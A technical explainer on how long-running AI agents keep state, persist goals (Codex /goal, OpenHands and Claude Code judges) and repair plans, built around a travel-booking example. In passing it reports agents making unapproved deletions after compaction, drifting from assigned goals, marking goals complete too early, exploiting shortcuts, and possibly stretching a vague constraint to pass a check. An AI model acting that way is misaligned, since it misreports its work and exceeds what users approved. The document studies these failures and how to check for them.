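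These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. Differences between the tasks probably explain more of the contrast with SKILL.state. The warehouse agent copies a fact into an obvious place, while the Mastermind agent has to combine each clue with all the earlier ones and can make a reasoning error at every update. The Mastermind games are also short, and SKILL.state had little advantage at ten steps either.

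Training a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to write better belief states narrowed the gap. In a simplified version of Wordle, the researchers calculated which symbols were still possible and rewarded the model when its belief state matched them. After this training, it averaged 9.0 wrong guesses, compared with 10.8 after training without this reward and 9.7 for a model trained with the full history.

That reward depends on knowing the correct answer. Of the tasks Lidayan and colleagues tested, the closest to working out what Ana wants is a programming task in which the agent has to question a user about what the code should do. For this task, they instead rewarded belief states from which the model could reconstruct the user's latest reply. The resulting code passed 47.9 per cent of the hidden tests, up from 45.5 without the reward, but the full history achieved 51.9 per cent, so the summary still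 lost some useful information.

In a third task, the agent searched for answers to as many as 16 factual questions and noted what it had found. The trained model did about as well as one with the full history, even though it got no special reward for accurate belief states. A list of answers found so far is much easier to keep correct than a set of deductions.

Most of the entries for Ana's trip are of this easier kind, such as a confirmation number or a price, which an assistant only has to copy. Conclusions are more difficult, for example that no other flight arrives before 18:00, and an assistant should be able to check those again.

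### Keeping a way back to the evidence

Some designs let the model return to earlier evidence, most simply by never removing it. In *StateAct* (Rozanov and Rei, 2024), the model restates the goal and its current state before every action, while the full transcript stays in the prompt. On ALFWorld, average success across five models rose from 58 to 66 per cent. Restating only the goal gave 65 per cent and restating only the state gave no improvement, so nearly all the gain there came from the reminder of the goal. In a crafting game, restating the state helped more. The state that these now-old models wrote was accurate only 88 per cent of the time, which would be a serious problem without the transcript.

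*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes ZipAct as replacing the history with separate goal, world and constraint states, much like the division between Ana's goal record and her execution state. The paper reports tests with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on tasks in which later requests depend on earlier ones. ZipAct matched the full transcript in mathematics. On group travel planning, it scored 25.2 on the more lenient of two measures of progress, compared with 88.4 for the transcript. Both did poorly on the strict measure, with 3.8 for ZipAct and 3.1 for the transcript. Li and colleagues were testing a rival to their own system, so these scores need some caution. Still, the gap on the lenient measure suggests that the compact state lost many details that the travel plans needed.

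Their own system, FlowState, keeps the full details in storage and shows the model only part of them. It divides what it stores into five types:

- *Preferences* are the user's requirements and constraints.
- *Knowledge* consists of results from tools.
- *Attributes* are facts drawn from those results.
- *Judgements* are the agent's own plans and decisions.
- *Artifacts* are finished pieces of work that the agent can reuse.

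Each entry can link to other entries and to the original tool results. For earlier requests, the model gets only an index of short summaries. For more detail, it opens an entry and can then follow the links in it.

Li and colleagues illustrate this with a hotel booking. A user books hotel A for $200 and plans to reconsider if hotel B becomes cheaper. Later B's price falls to $160, but cancelling A costs $80, so switching would cost $240. An agent that kept only "hotel A, $200" would switch and lose $40. FlowState can open the earlier decision, follow its link to the cancellation terms, and keep hotel A. Ana's assistant would need the same kind of link after the flight sells out, because her cheapest trip may depend on whether the assistant can still change the hotel.

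On group travel planning, FlowState scored 91.9 on the lenient measure and 12.6 on the strict one, and used 44 per cent fewer tokens than the transcript, but it completed only 0.74 per cent of the trips in full. On τ³-Bench, a successor to τ-Bench, it passed 78.0 per cent of airline tasks and 81.6 per cent of retail tasks, compared with 58.0 and 73.7 per cent for the transcript.

A version that kept all the stored states in view, with no index or links to open, did worse than the full system on travel, with a strict score of 9.4. In web shopping it made slightly more progress but completed fewer purchases, and it used more than twice as many tokens.

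The systems differ mainly in what they do with evidence once a step is over.

| System | What the model reads when it acts | Can it return to earlier evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| StateAct | The full transcript, with the goal and state restated | Yes, all of it is in the prompt |
| ZipAct | Goal, world and constraint states | Only if the states include it |
| Learned programs (Chittepu and colleagues) | The task instruction and the state | Only if the state includes it |
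| SKILL.state | The procedure, the state and the latest observation | Only if the state includes it |
| ABBEL | The instructions and a written belief state | Only if the belief state includes it |
| FlowState | The current request, the latest tool result, the open entries and an index of the rest | Yes, by opening entries and following links |

For an assistant like Ana's, FlowState's arrangement looks like the best compromise, because storage is cheap and only the model's input needs to stay short. But the model has to pick out the old entries that matter from one-line summaries. If the summary of her hotel booking doesn't mention cancellation, the model may never open the full entry.

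### Tests with a goal that stays the same

Most of these experiments provide little evidence about what happens when the user's goal changes. SKILL.state treats its procedure as fixed, and the warehouse agent's job is the same at step 200 as at step 1. Chittepu and colleagues keep the task instruction outside the state, in a part of the prompt that doesn't change during a task. Some of their programs also copy the target object into the state, but hiding that copy made no measurable difference, because the model could still read the instruction. These experiments mainly test execution state, meaning what the agent has done and where things are.

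τ-Bench is a partial exception. In SKILL.state, a customer's message is only the latest observation, so it disappears after one step unless the model writes the request into the state. The good results there suggest that a state can hold a user's wishes as well as facts about the world. Badhe and colleagues don't report separately on customers who revised a request, though, and those are the cases in which Dokme and Heck found old values regaining influence. Genie, which also interprets each message without most of the conversation, is closer to a test of changing goals, but it needs a developer to define the fields for each task.

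SKILL.state could easily process Ana's second message. The model would replace 11 May with 10 May and leave the 18:00 limit alone, so later searches couldn't use the old date by mistake. But the state would no longer show that she had set the limit for a different day. FlowState stores her earlier requests, so the assistant could go back to her first message and notice that the limit might not apply to 10 May. FlowState also doesn't let the agent delete entries from earlier requests, so her preference for 11 May would stay in the index, and the model would have to recognise it as out of date.

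## Goals that persist through a long task

An assistant can also keep the whole transcript and store the user's goal beside it. OpenAI's Codex does this with a command called `/goal`. Willison (2026), in *Codex CLI 0.128.0 adds /goal*, reported its arrival on 30 April, and gihyo.jp (2026) reported the general release on 21 May. Codex normally waits for the user after each turn, which runs from one input to the agent's closing message. With a goal set, it instead checks whether it has reached the goal and starts another turn if it hasn't.

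### What goes into a Codex goal

OpenAI's *Using Goals in Codex* lists six parts of a well-written goal. The table shows OpenAI's example, a web shop with a slow checkout, beside what Ana might write.

| Part | OpenAI's example | Ana's trip |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 95 per cent of checkout requests take less than 120 milliseconds | In Lisbon by 18:00 on 10 May, home on 13 May |
| Verification surface | The checkout benchmark | Confirmations from the airline and the hotel |
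| Constraints | The correctness tests still pass | At most €900, hotel within walking distance of the venue |
| Boundaries | Only the checkout service, the benchmark's files and related tests | Only the two booking sites she has an account with |
| Iteration policy | After each attempt, record the change, the result and the best next experiment | If a flight is gone, try the next cheapest that arrives in time |
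| Blocked stop condition | If no valid path remains, report the attempts, the evidence and the input needed | If no trip fits, report which requirements conflict |

Ana's goal record already had the first three parts. The last two matter when her flight sells out, because the assistant uses them to choose another flight and to decide when to consult her.

OpenAI advises against using a goal for a quick edit, or for a request like "Make this better", which has no defined end point. It also suggests that users have Codex draft the goal from a plain description, then tighten the draft before starting.

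### When the work continues

Codex attaches the goal to a thread, which is one session with its conversation and results, so the goal doesn't affect other projects. OpenAI describes four states. Codex may keep working on an active goal, but waits for the user when a goal is paused. A goal is complete when it has passed a check against evidence, and budget-limited when it has used up its token allowance. Once a goal is budget-limited, Codex starts no new work, summarises its progress and any obstacles, and suggests the next step. Shi's *Codex Source Dive (II)*, an independent reading of the source code, lists two more states, blocked and usage-limited.

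When a turn ends, Codex automatically starts another only if the goal is active and within budget, no other work is pending, and no user message is waiting. If the user writes while Codex is busy, it therefore handles that message before starting another automatic turn. An interruption pauses the goal. Codex also doesn't start another turn after one that only produces a plan, or after an automatic turn with no tool call. The tool-call rule prevents it from using tokens just to repeat that it will continue.

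The model can start a goal and mark it complete. Only the user or the system can pause, resume or clear a goal, or declare its budget spent. Users of the Codex app can also edit the goal's text, according to OpenAI's list of commands. A model that gets stuck therefore can't make its job easier by rewriting the goal, but it can still mark the goal complete too early.

An audit guards against that. *Goal Mode in Codex CLI* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the model has to turn the objective into concrete deliverables, match each requirement to a piece of evidence, and inspect that evidence. Passing tests don't count as proof if the goal includes requirements the tests don't cover. In the checkout example, an improvement from 180 to 135 milliseconds isn't enough, and neither is 110 milliseconds with a failed correctness test. If the benchmark won't run, Codex should report that instead of claiming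 success.

The wording of a goal can make it much easier to complete. OpenAI had Codex reproduce *Deep Hedging*, a finance paper on neural networks that hedge investments. Codex couldn't replay the work exactly because the paper doesn't include the random seeds or the saved models. The goal was "the strongest evidence-backed reproduction", plus a report that separated approximate results from blocked ones, so Codex could complete it without an exact reproduction. Such a goal is reasonable for research, but if Ana asked for a trip or a good explanation of why there isn't one, her assistant could complete the goal without arranging a trip.

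### Free text in a structured record

The Codex record contains structured fields, but the objective is one of them and holds ordinary prose. A simplified version for Ana, with invented figures, might look like this:

```
objective:     "Arrange my trip to the Lisbon conference. Arrive by
                18:00 on 10 May, return on 13 May, at most €900 in
                all, hotel within walking distance of the venue.
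                Done when airline and hotel have both confirmed."
status:        active
token budget:  200,000
tokens used:   31,400
time spent:    12 minutes
```

The program can stop the work at 200,000 tokens because that limit has its own field, but it can't enforce the €900 spending limit, which is only a phrase in the objective. The model has to recognise the phrase as a constraint, decide whether it covers the airport taxi, and calculate how much money is left. The execution state may also be prose, since OpenAI advises users to have Codex keep a short progress log.

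Changes to the goal are a bigger problem. OpenAI invites users to adjust constraints with follow-up messages while a goal is running, but editing the goal text is a separate action. Suppose Ana's goal included the date 11 May and she later wrote "make it the 10th instead". Her correction would go into the transcript, but the goal text would still contain 11 May. Codex would then present the old date at the start of every automatic turn until she or the program edited the goal text.

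Free text lets users add conditions that no designer planned for. Trail of Bits' *How we use /goal to find bugs in Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a goal that the security firm uses to find software flaws. The goal requires exactly one critical, previously unreported vulnerability and specifies in detail what the attacker may control. Each time a model finds a shortcut, the team prohibits it in the next version of the prompt.

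### Who decides that the goal is complete

In Codex, the model that does the work also audits it, while OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, uses a second model as a judge. According to OpenHands' *Goal Completion Loop*, the agent works until it considers itself finished, and the judge then reads the transcript for evidence such as file contents and test results. The judge returns a probability that the whole objective is "provably" done, a yes or no, and a description of what is missing. If the answer is no, the program sends that description to the agent as its next instruction. If the program can't read the judge's reply, it counts the goal as incomplete.

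Claude Code works in a similar way but uses a smaller judge, according to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*.

| | Codex | OpenHands | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | The working model | A separate model instance, which may be the same model | A small, fast model, by default Claude Haiku |
| What the judge can inspect | Files, tests, logs and other results | The transcript, without the agent's system prompt | The condition and the conversation |
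| Possible outcomes | Complete, or more work | Complete, or a list of what is missing | Met, not yet met, or impossible |
| Limit on the work | Token budget | 10 rounds by default | Any limit the user writes into the condition |

A separate judge isn't evaluating its own work, but in both OpenHands and Claude Code it can only read the conversation. Anthropic therefore advises users to choose conditions that Claude's own output can demonstrate. For Ana's trip, the airline's confirmation has to appear in the conversation, because a judge that sees only "I've booked the flight" must either trust the agent or risk rejecting a real booking. To save tokens, OpenHands also omits the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) from what the judge reads, so the judge couldn't check the €900 limit if it appeared only there.

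None of the three guides gives an error rate for its check. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers replace the judge with a program for conditions that code can test, such as Ana's €900 limit.

All of these designs test for completion after the agent has acted, which is too late for a maintenance goal such as Ana's spending limit. Her limit would also need a check before each payment.

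### Three ways a stored goal might help

OpenAI presents the persistent goal as a way to stop Codex from losing sight of its target. Goal drift is the failure it would have to prevent, and a stored goal could help in three ways:

- *Survival.* The goal outlasts compaction, because the program stores it outside the transcript and can put it back.
- *Restatement.* The program repeats the goal close to the point where the model acts.
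- *Checking.* A judge or a piece of code has something definite to compare the work with.

The inbox experiment from the first section provides some evidence about goal survival, since the agent made unapproved deletions only after compaction. The main experiments on goal drift keep the goal in the system prompt throughout, so they are useful for measuring how much drift remains when the goal is never lost, but they don't test survival.

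### Drift with the goal in plain view

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, made the first systematic measurement. Their agent manages investments for a fictional firm, and its system prompt gives it one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it holds. Each step is one quarter of trading. The agent receives emails and news articles that contain arguments for the other goal but no instruction to switch to it.

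The drift score compares each run with one that has no such pressure. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into suitable stocks without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.2. The researchers tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, with 20 random variations of each run.

After 30 steps with a prompt that only stated the goal, the scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. When the prompt also told the agent that this was its "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other, the drift almost disappeared. So the wording of a goal can greatly affect drift even when its content stays the same.

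A harder version had the agent pursue profit first, as a means to its emissions goal, and switch to that goal once the fund reached a certain size. In 240 runs, some with a first phase of more than 90,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a first phase of only 16 steps. Agents were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones. An assistant could make the same mistake with Ana's trip by finding a flight for her new date and leaving the hotel booked for the old one.

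To find the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues replaced the whole first phase with a single repeated token, which kept the system prompt just as far from the agent's later decisions. Drift was much lower in nearly every case. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. The agents seem to have been continuing a pattern in the transcript rather than forgetting a distant instruction. The researchers call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

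If this is right, restating the goal won't always help, because a long record of contrary behaviour can still outweigh it.

### Drift inherited from a weaker agent

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the trading test on models from 2025, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They measured drift from the current state of the portfolio:

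drift = 0.5 − 0.5 × (*S* − *M*) / *T*,

where *S* is the amount in stocks that suit the goal, *M* the amount in stocks that don't, and *T* the total budget. An agent that has invested everything correctly scores 0, and one that has invested everything wrongly scores 1. Unlike the earlier score, this one returns to 0 if the agent corrects its mistakes.

Under the original pressure, the newer models showed essentially no drift over 30 steps. The researchers then had them continue for 10 steps from the transcript of a GPT-4o-mini agent that had drifted. Qwen3-235B and standard Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The versions of Gemini and Claude that reason before answering usually identified the right goal but had trouble carrying it out. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably recovered.

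In the longest version of the switching task, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered within 10 steps. Most other models invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

Another of their tests resembles changing the goal record while keeping the transcript. After a model had pursued profit for 15 steps, the researchers changed the goal in its system prompt to minimising emissions and had it continue from its own transcript. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version of Claude and the GPT and Gemini models switched. Nothing in the conversation announced the change, whereas Ana's assistant would also have her message about 10 May. Still, the result shows that replacing a goal in the record doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the new one.

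Some apparent drift may come from an unclear goal. GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt specified that the budget included stocks the fund already held. This clarification did little for most of the other models.

Menon and colleagues also added a user message, directly after the system prompt, that asked for the opposite goal. The two GPT-5 models kept to the system prompt in every run, while the Gemini models and the standard Claude mostly followed the user. Following the user counts as a failure in this test, but an assistant should follow Ana when she changes her mind. It needs to distinguish a new request from Ana and an email that argues for something else. Obedience to the system prompt also didn't predict resistance to drift. Qwen3-235B ranked just behind the GPT-5 models in this test but was among the worst at resisting drift after a takeover.

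The effect depends on the task. In a simulated emergency department, the agent's goal was to put insured patients first, but it was under pressure to treat the sickest first. After a takeover under that pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The simulation involves simpler decisions, and each experiment had only five runs. It is also an odd test of reliability, because many people would prefer an agent that drifted towards treating the sickest first.

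### What reminders do

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, come closest to isolating the effect of restating the goal. They used τ-Bench, the customer-service test from the previous section, but tested models that played the customer. Each model received a customer's goal and had to stick to it throughout the conversation. In one condition, the researchers restated the goal at turns 4 and 7.

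One measure of drift was the KL divergence between the model's next-token probabilities and those of GPT-4.1 given the same goal and conversation. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and rises as they differ. For the second measure, another model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how well they fitted the customer's goal and character.

| Model | Divergence without reminders | With reminders | Score without reminders | With reminders |
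|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.83 | 5.39 | 2.84 | 3.30 |
| Qwen2 7B | 6.82 | 6.38 | 2.86 | 3.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.88 | 6.07 | 2.69 | 3.42 |

Divergence fell by 6 to 12 per cent and the scores rose by 16 to 27 per cent. The scores are easier to interpret, because a model can use different words from GPT-4.1 and still pursue the right goal.

Without reminders, drift levelled off instead of growing. To explain this, Dongre and colleagues fitted a straight line to the changes from turn to turn,

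*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ,

where *D*ₜ is the divergence at turn *t*. The change is zero when *D* = −*a*/*b*, which they take as the level where drift settles. For Llama 8B, this level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 with reminders, but for Llama 70B it rose from 14.8 to 15.7.

The researchers interpret a negative slope, *b*, as a force that pulls the model back towards its goal, but random variation in the divergence around a fixed average would also produce a slope of about −1. The slopes for Llama 70B were −1.05 and −1.01. For Llama 8B with reminders, the slope was −2.44, which implies growing swings, with each deviation from the supposed resting level followed by one 1.44 times as large in the opposite direction. The claim that drift levels off therefore rests on the raw measurements, which cover short conversations. The researchers' other task, rewriting a text under conflicting instructions,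 lasted eight turns, whereas a Codex goal can run for hours.

The StateAct experiment from the previous section is firmer evidence for restating the goal, since nearly all of its gain on household tasks came from repeating the goal before every action. Codex repeats the goal less often. Willison notes that Codex injects its continuation prompt at the end of a turn, and by the hundredth tool call of the next turn, that reminder may be far back in the context.

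### A check while the work is under way

None of the three drift experiments includes a checker, so they can't show whether one would help. Many of the errors would have been easy to detect. For example, a few lines of code could add up the unsuitable stocks after each quarter and prompt the agent to sell them. This might not always work, because some agents identified the right goal and still failed to act on it.

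A model that judges the agent's work by reading the transcript may be less dependable than code that compares Ana's hotel dates with her stored arrival date. The code doesn't need the transcript, but a model judging an agent that has been drifting for a while reads the same kind of record that misled Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. None of these studies tested whether it would mislead a judge too.

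## Retrying, repairing and replanning after a failed action

When the €420 flight sells out, Ana's wishes stay the same and her hotel booking is still valid. The assistant has to work out which parts of its plan the failure affects and what it can still use.

### How actions fail

In the simplest kind of failure, the action returns an error message, for example when the airline's site rejects the purchase because no seats are left. An action can also seem to succeed without having its intended effect, as when the site takes Ana's payment but never issues a ticket. Or the action may work, but a condition that a later step needs stops holding afterward. The hotel might confirm Ana's room, then cancel it a week later because it has overbooked.

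An assistant can detect an error from the reply alone. To notice a missing effect, it has to look for the effect itself, such as a ticket number. To notice that a condition has lapsed, it has to check again later without being prompted.

Timeouts are hard to handle because the error doesn't show whether the action succeeded. If the site stops responding during payment, the assistant may already have bought the ticket, and trying again could leave Ana with two.

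### Monitoring a plan

To judge which sub-tasks a failure affects, an assistant needs to know the preconditions and effects of each action. One sub-task depends on another if it needs something that the other makes true. A taxi from the airport would depend on the flight's landing time, so a new flight could mean a new taxi. Ana's flight and hotel are connected only by the €900 they share, so a more expensive flight leaves less for the hotel.

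Describing actions by their preconditions and effects goes back to STRIPS, a planner for a wheeled robot that pushed boxes between rooms at the Stanford Research Institute. A companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot while it carried out a plan. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) wanted PLANEX to skip steps that had become unnecessary, and to respond to a failed step by repeating part of the plan or calling for a new one. Replanning after every step would have avoided many of these problems, but they thought it would take too much planning effort.

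Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, explains how PLANEX did this. For each point in a plan, it computes a kernel, the set of facts that must be true for the remaining steps to reach the goal. It works backwards from the kernel after the last step, which is the goal itself:

*K*ᵢ = *pre*ᵢ ∪ (*K*ᵢ₊₁ − *add*ᵢ).

In words, the kernel before step *i* contains that step's preconditions, plus everything in the next kernel that the step doesn't itself make true. Leaving out prices, the kernels for Ana's original plan are:

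| Point in the plan | Facts that must be true | What to do if they are |
|---|---|---|
| After both steps | Hotel booked, flight booked | Stop |
| Before buying the flight | Hotel booked, seat available | Buy the flight |
| Before booking the hotel | Room available, seat available | Book the hotel |

Before each action, PLANEX checks the kernels from the end of the plan backwards and acts on the first one that holds. If Ana's employer had already bought her a flight, the top row would hold and the assistant would stop. If the hotel cancelled her room while rooms and seats were still available, only the bottom row would hold, and the assistant would book again. Once the flight sells out, no row holds and the assistant needs a new plan.

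The bottom row includes the seat, even though booking a hotel doesn't require one. An assistant that checked the whole row would notice a sold-out flight before it committed €300 to a hotel.

Fikes describes an imagined run in which the robot has to push together three boxes, two in one room and one in the next. The robot's model of the world is wrong in several ways. On its way to the first box, it bumps into a box missing from the model, photographs it and records its position. The same kernel still holds, so PLANEX runs the same action again, and this time the robot goes around the obstacle. The robot then finds that the first box is already next to the second, so PLANEX skips pushing them together.

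Next, the robot finds that the door to the other room is closed, and no kernel holds. PLANEX gives STRIPS each kernel as a possible goal, and STRIPS finds a way to bring the third box through another room. Then only the last step of the original plan remains. Replanning here means finding a way back to some point in the old plan. Fikes expected that this would often take only one or two new steps.

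The example also shows the limits of monitoring. PLANEX checks facts against its stored model, so it doesn't detect that the door is closed until the robot gets there. An assistant that relies on an hour-old flight search has the same problem.

Most language-model assistants choose each action afresh, which is close to replanning after every step, an approach Fikes and colleagues rejected as too inefficient. The assistants still need to keep track of a plan, because some of its steps have already cost money.

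### Four responses to a failure

An assistant can respond to a failed action in four ways:

- A retry runs the same action again.
- Plan repair changes only the part of the plan that the failure affects.
- Replanning makes a new plan from the present situation towards the same goal.
- Giving up means stopping and telling the user why.

The boundaries between retrying, repairing and replanning aren't sharp. If PLANEX's robot finds a locked door between the second and third rooms on its route, PLANEX may be able to send it through a fourth room instead, by repeating the step with different rooms filled in. That is more than a retry but doesn't require a new plan. Buying Ana a different flight is similar, since the sub-task is still to buy a flight.

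*Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) defines replanning more narrowly, as calling a planner on the new situation without considering the original plan. The new situation still includes whatever the old plan has already done, so an assistant that replans for Ana has to start with a €300 hotel booking and its cancellation terms.

Building on PLANEX's order of checks, an assistant could respond to a failure as follows:

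1. Find out what is now true. Check whether the action had any effect, what is booked and how much money is left, and update the execution state.
2. Check whether the goal is already met, or whether the failed step is no longer needed. If so, stop or skip the step.
3. Retry if the cause looks temporary and a second attempt can't do harm, such as charging Ana twice. Set a limit on the number of attempts.
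4. Otherwise, look for another way to get what the failed sub-task was meant to provide, and leave the rest of the plan alone. Check each candidate against every constraint.
5. If none passes, search again with the finished sub-tasks open to change, and count the cost of undoing them.
6. If a plan passes, check that its conditions still hold before each step, starting with any that would be hard to reverse.
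7. If no plan passes, stop and tell the user which requirements conflict and what each way out would cost.

When the flight is sold out, the assistant can skip the retry and look for alternatives. Retrying might make sense if the site had timed out, or later if someone cancelled a seat.

A common mistake would be to skip from step 4 to step 7. An assistant that treats confirmed bookings as fixed may report that no trip is possible even when a different combination of bookings would work.

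### Is it easier to repair a plan?

*Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation* (Nebel and Koehler, 1995) showed that fixing an existing plan isn't guaranteed to take less work than making a new one. In the paper's version of the problem, a program receives an old plan, a new situation or goal, and a number *k*. It has to decide whether any plan solves the new problem and keeps at least *k* steps of the old one. If *k* is zero, this is the ordinary planning problem, so repair can't be easier in general.

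Repairing a plan can even be harder than making a new one. For some restricted kinds of planning, a program can decide whether a plan exists in polynomial time, where the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Yet deciding whether such a plan can keep *k* old steps is NP-complete, even when the new goal differs from the old one in a single condition. No known method solves NP-complete problems in polynomial time in the worst case. The extra difficulty comes from trying to save as much of the old plan as possible instead of accepting any plan that works. Dropping that requirement removes the extra difficulty, but repair still isn't guaranteed to be faster than starting afresh.

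These are worst cases, and Nebel and Koehler expected reuse to save time in some situations. The worst case also matters little for a trip with two bookings. With 200 flights and 100 hotels, there are only 20,000 pairs, which ordinary code can check almost instantly.

A better reason to repair Ana's plan is to avoid needless changes. Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), in *Plan stability*, argued that a new plan should stay close to the one it replaces. Babli and colleagues give the measure they used. If *π* is the old plan and *π*′ the new one, each treated as a set of actions, the distance between them is

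*d*(*π*′, *π*) = |*π*′ − *π*| + |*π* − *π*′|,

the number of actions added plus the number dropped. A smaller distance means a more stable plan.

Fox and colleagues built a repair method on an existing planner, LPG, and compared it with planning from scratch. Repair produced more stable plans and could do so more efficiently. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) summarises their result as faster planning with fewer revisions.

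These experimental results are consistent with the worst-case proofs. The experiments measured performance on particular problems, and the LPG method didn't have to find the closest possible plan, which is the requirement that can make repair harder. *Optimising the Stability in Plan Repair via Compilation*, a later paper, presents what it describes as the first method guaranteed to find the closest possible plan.

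Stability does more than save computing time. Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues note in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning* that Fox's team also wanted to reduce the mental effort for people following the plan and the strain on whatever carries it out. Ana, for example, may already have given a colleague her hotel's address, which she would have to correct if the new plan changed the hotel.

Nebel and Koehler see little point in keeping as many old steps as possible just to save computation, but they accept that it makes sense in replanning if dropping a planned step has a cost, as it would with a cancellation fee.

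### What a count of changed steps misses

The distance measure treats every action alike, so dropping a search the assistant hadn't yet run counts as much as cancelling a hotel. It also ignores order. Talamadupula and colleagues point out that a plan to do *a* then *b* has distance zero from a plan to do *b* then *a*, although the two may have different results.

They illustrate a deeper problem with a traveller who is flying from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stopover in Las Vegas, where a local friend has arranged to meet her at the airport. Then a cheaper fare appears. The traveller may have a non-refundable ticket and a deadline in Los Angeles, and a new plan has to take both into account. But she has promised her friend only a meeting, so the assistant may change her flights as long as the two can still meet. Keeping most of the old itinerary doesn't help if the new one passes through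 Las Vegas at the wrong time.

Babli and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for several agents that share resources. They measure how far a new plan departs from the objects the old one used, such as things the agent has booked, instead of counting actions. In their experiments, plans equally far from the original by the usual measures could disrupt other agents to different degrees. Compared with both replanning and stability-based repair, their method could reduce how often other agents had to revise their plans. When failures were unavoidable, it could reduce the time those agents lost.

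For Ana, the relevant measure is what it would take to undo the assistant's existing arrangements, including money, effort and disruption to other people's plans. A simple count of changes is useful for choosing between otherwise equally good plans.

### Three ways to replace the flight

Suppose the assistant's new search finds two round trips that arrive on 10 May and have a suitable return on 13 May. One costs €640 and lands at 16:00, and the other costs €450 and lands at 21:00. The current hotel charges €50 to cancel and refunds the rest. Another hotel within walking distance of the venue has a room at €70 a night.

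| Plan | Flight | Hotel | Total | Does it meet the record? | Distance from the old plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | €640, lands at 16:00 | Keep, €300 | €940 | No, €40 over budget | 2 |
| B | €450, lands at 21:00 | Keep, €300 | €750 | No, three hours late | 2 |
| C | €640, lands at 16:00 | Cancel for €50, then three nights at €70 | €900 | Yes | 4 |

Plans A and B are plan repairs. Each drops the sold-out flight and adds another, so its distance from the original plan is 2. But both break a requirement, and an assistant that never reopens a finished sub-task has no other options.

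Plan C changes the hotel, which the assistant had already marked as done. The new room costs €210, and the cancellation fee brings the hotel total to €260 instead of €300. That saves exactly the €40 by which plan A exceeds the budget. Plan C drops one action and adds three, so it is the furthest of the three plans from the old one, but it is the only one that meets every recorded constraint. Stability is therefore a bad way to choose between plans until the assistant has discarded those that violate a recorded constraint.

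The order of the steps also matters, because the flight or the new room could sell out while the assistant is working. If the assistant bought the flight first, the total would rise to €940. If someone else then took the last room at €70, Ana would be left with plan A, which she never agreed to.

A safer order is to book the new room, cancel the old one and then buy the flight. Ana's total goes from €300 to €510, falls to €260 after the refund and ends at €900. It never exceeds her limit, and she always has somewhere to stay. If the flight sells out before the last step, she will have changed hotels for a flight she can't take, but the assistant will have €640 left to spend on another instead of €600. It can reduce this risk by checking the seat, the fare and the cancellation terms just before it starts, as PLANEX checks a kernel.

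This plan has no margin, so a €1 booking charge or an overnight rise in the cancellation fee to €60 would push it over the limit.

### Who may change what

Plan C changes only how the assistant meets Ana's request. She asked for a hotel within walking distance, and the assistant chose the specific hotel, so it may replace that hotel with another that satisfies the record. If she has also asked to approve any payment in advance, the assistant needs her approval for the new trip, but she doesn't need to change her request. She may still dislike the new hotel for a reason missing from the record.

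Plan A needs another €40 and plan B needs a later arrival time. Either would change the goal or a constraint, which only Ana can approve. The assistant can tell her what each plan would require. Even if most travellers would pay the €40, the assistant shouldn't decide on her behalf that the limit was approximate.

Code can apply this distinction by checking the finished plan against each line of the record. If every line holds, the assistant has changed only its own choices. If any line fails, the assistant must ask or stop. The check works less well for a phrase like "walking distance", because an assistant could stretch it from ten minutes to forty to make a plan pass, which would relax the constraint without appearing to.

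Some planners make these trade-offs automatically. Talamadupula and colleagues treat replanning as a search for a new plan under a set of extra constraints. The set is empty when the planner starts over. Plan repair adds a preference for keeping the old steps, and promises to other agents can be added in the same way. These commitments are soft, so the planner may break one and accept a penalty. This is reasonable because a change in the world can make some commitments impossible to keep.

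The scoring then determines what the planner gives up. In their experiments, a plan gained 500 points for reaching an ordinary goal, lost 1,000 for missing one, and lost 1,000 for each step of the old plan it failed to repeat. Other things being equal, dropping two old steps was therefore worse than missing a goal. The researchers warn that the results depend on these values. An assistant with similar scoring might choose plan B for Ana because keeping the hotel outweighed the late arrival.

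The assistant would do better to treat its own bookings as soft constraints and Ana's requirements as firm ones, unless she has said she would trade one requirement for another. It can then weigh the €50 fee for changing hotels against the alternatives, while 18:00 is a condition on the whole trip.

### Means recorded as ends

The assistant can find plan C only if its record separates what Ana wants from how it chose to provide it. Suppose that, after booking the hotel, it had added a line to her goal record:

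```
constraints:  total cost at most €900
              hotel within walking distance of the venue
              stay at the hotel booked for €300
```

The last line is true of the current plan, but it makes plan C violate the record. The assistant will then report that no trip is possible, or ask Ana for €40 that she doesn't need to spend. Making the original flight a requirement would be worse, because no plan could meet that requirement once the flight sold out.

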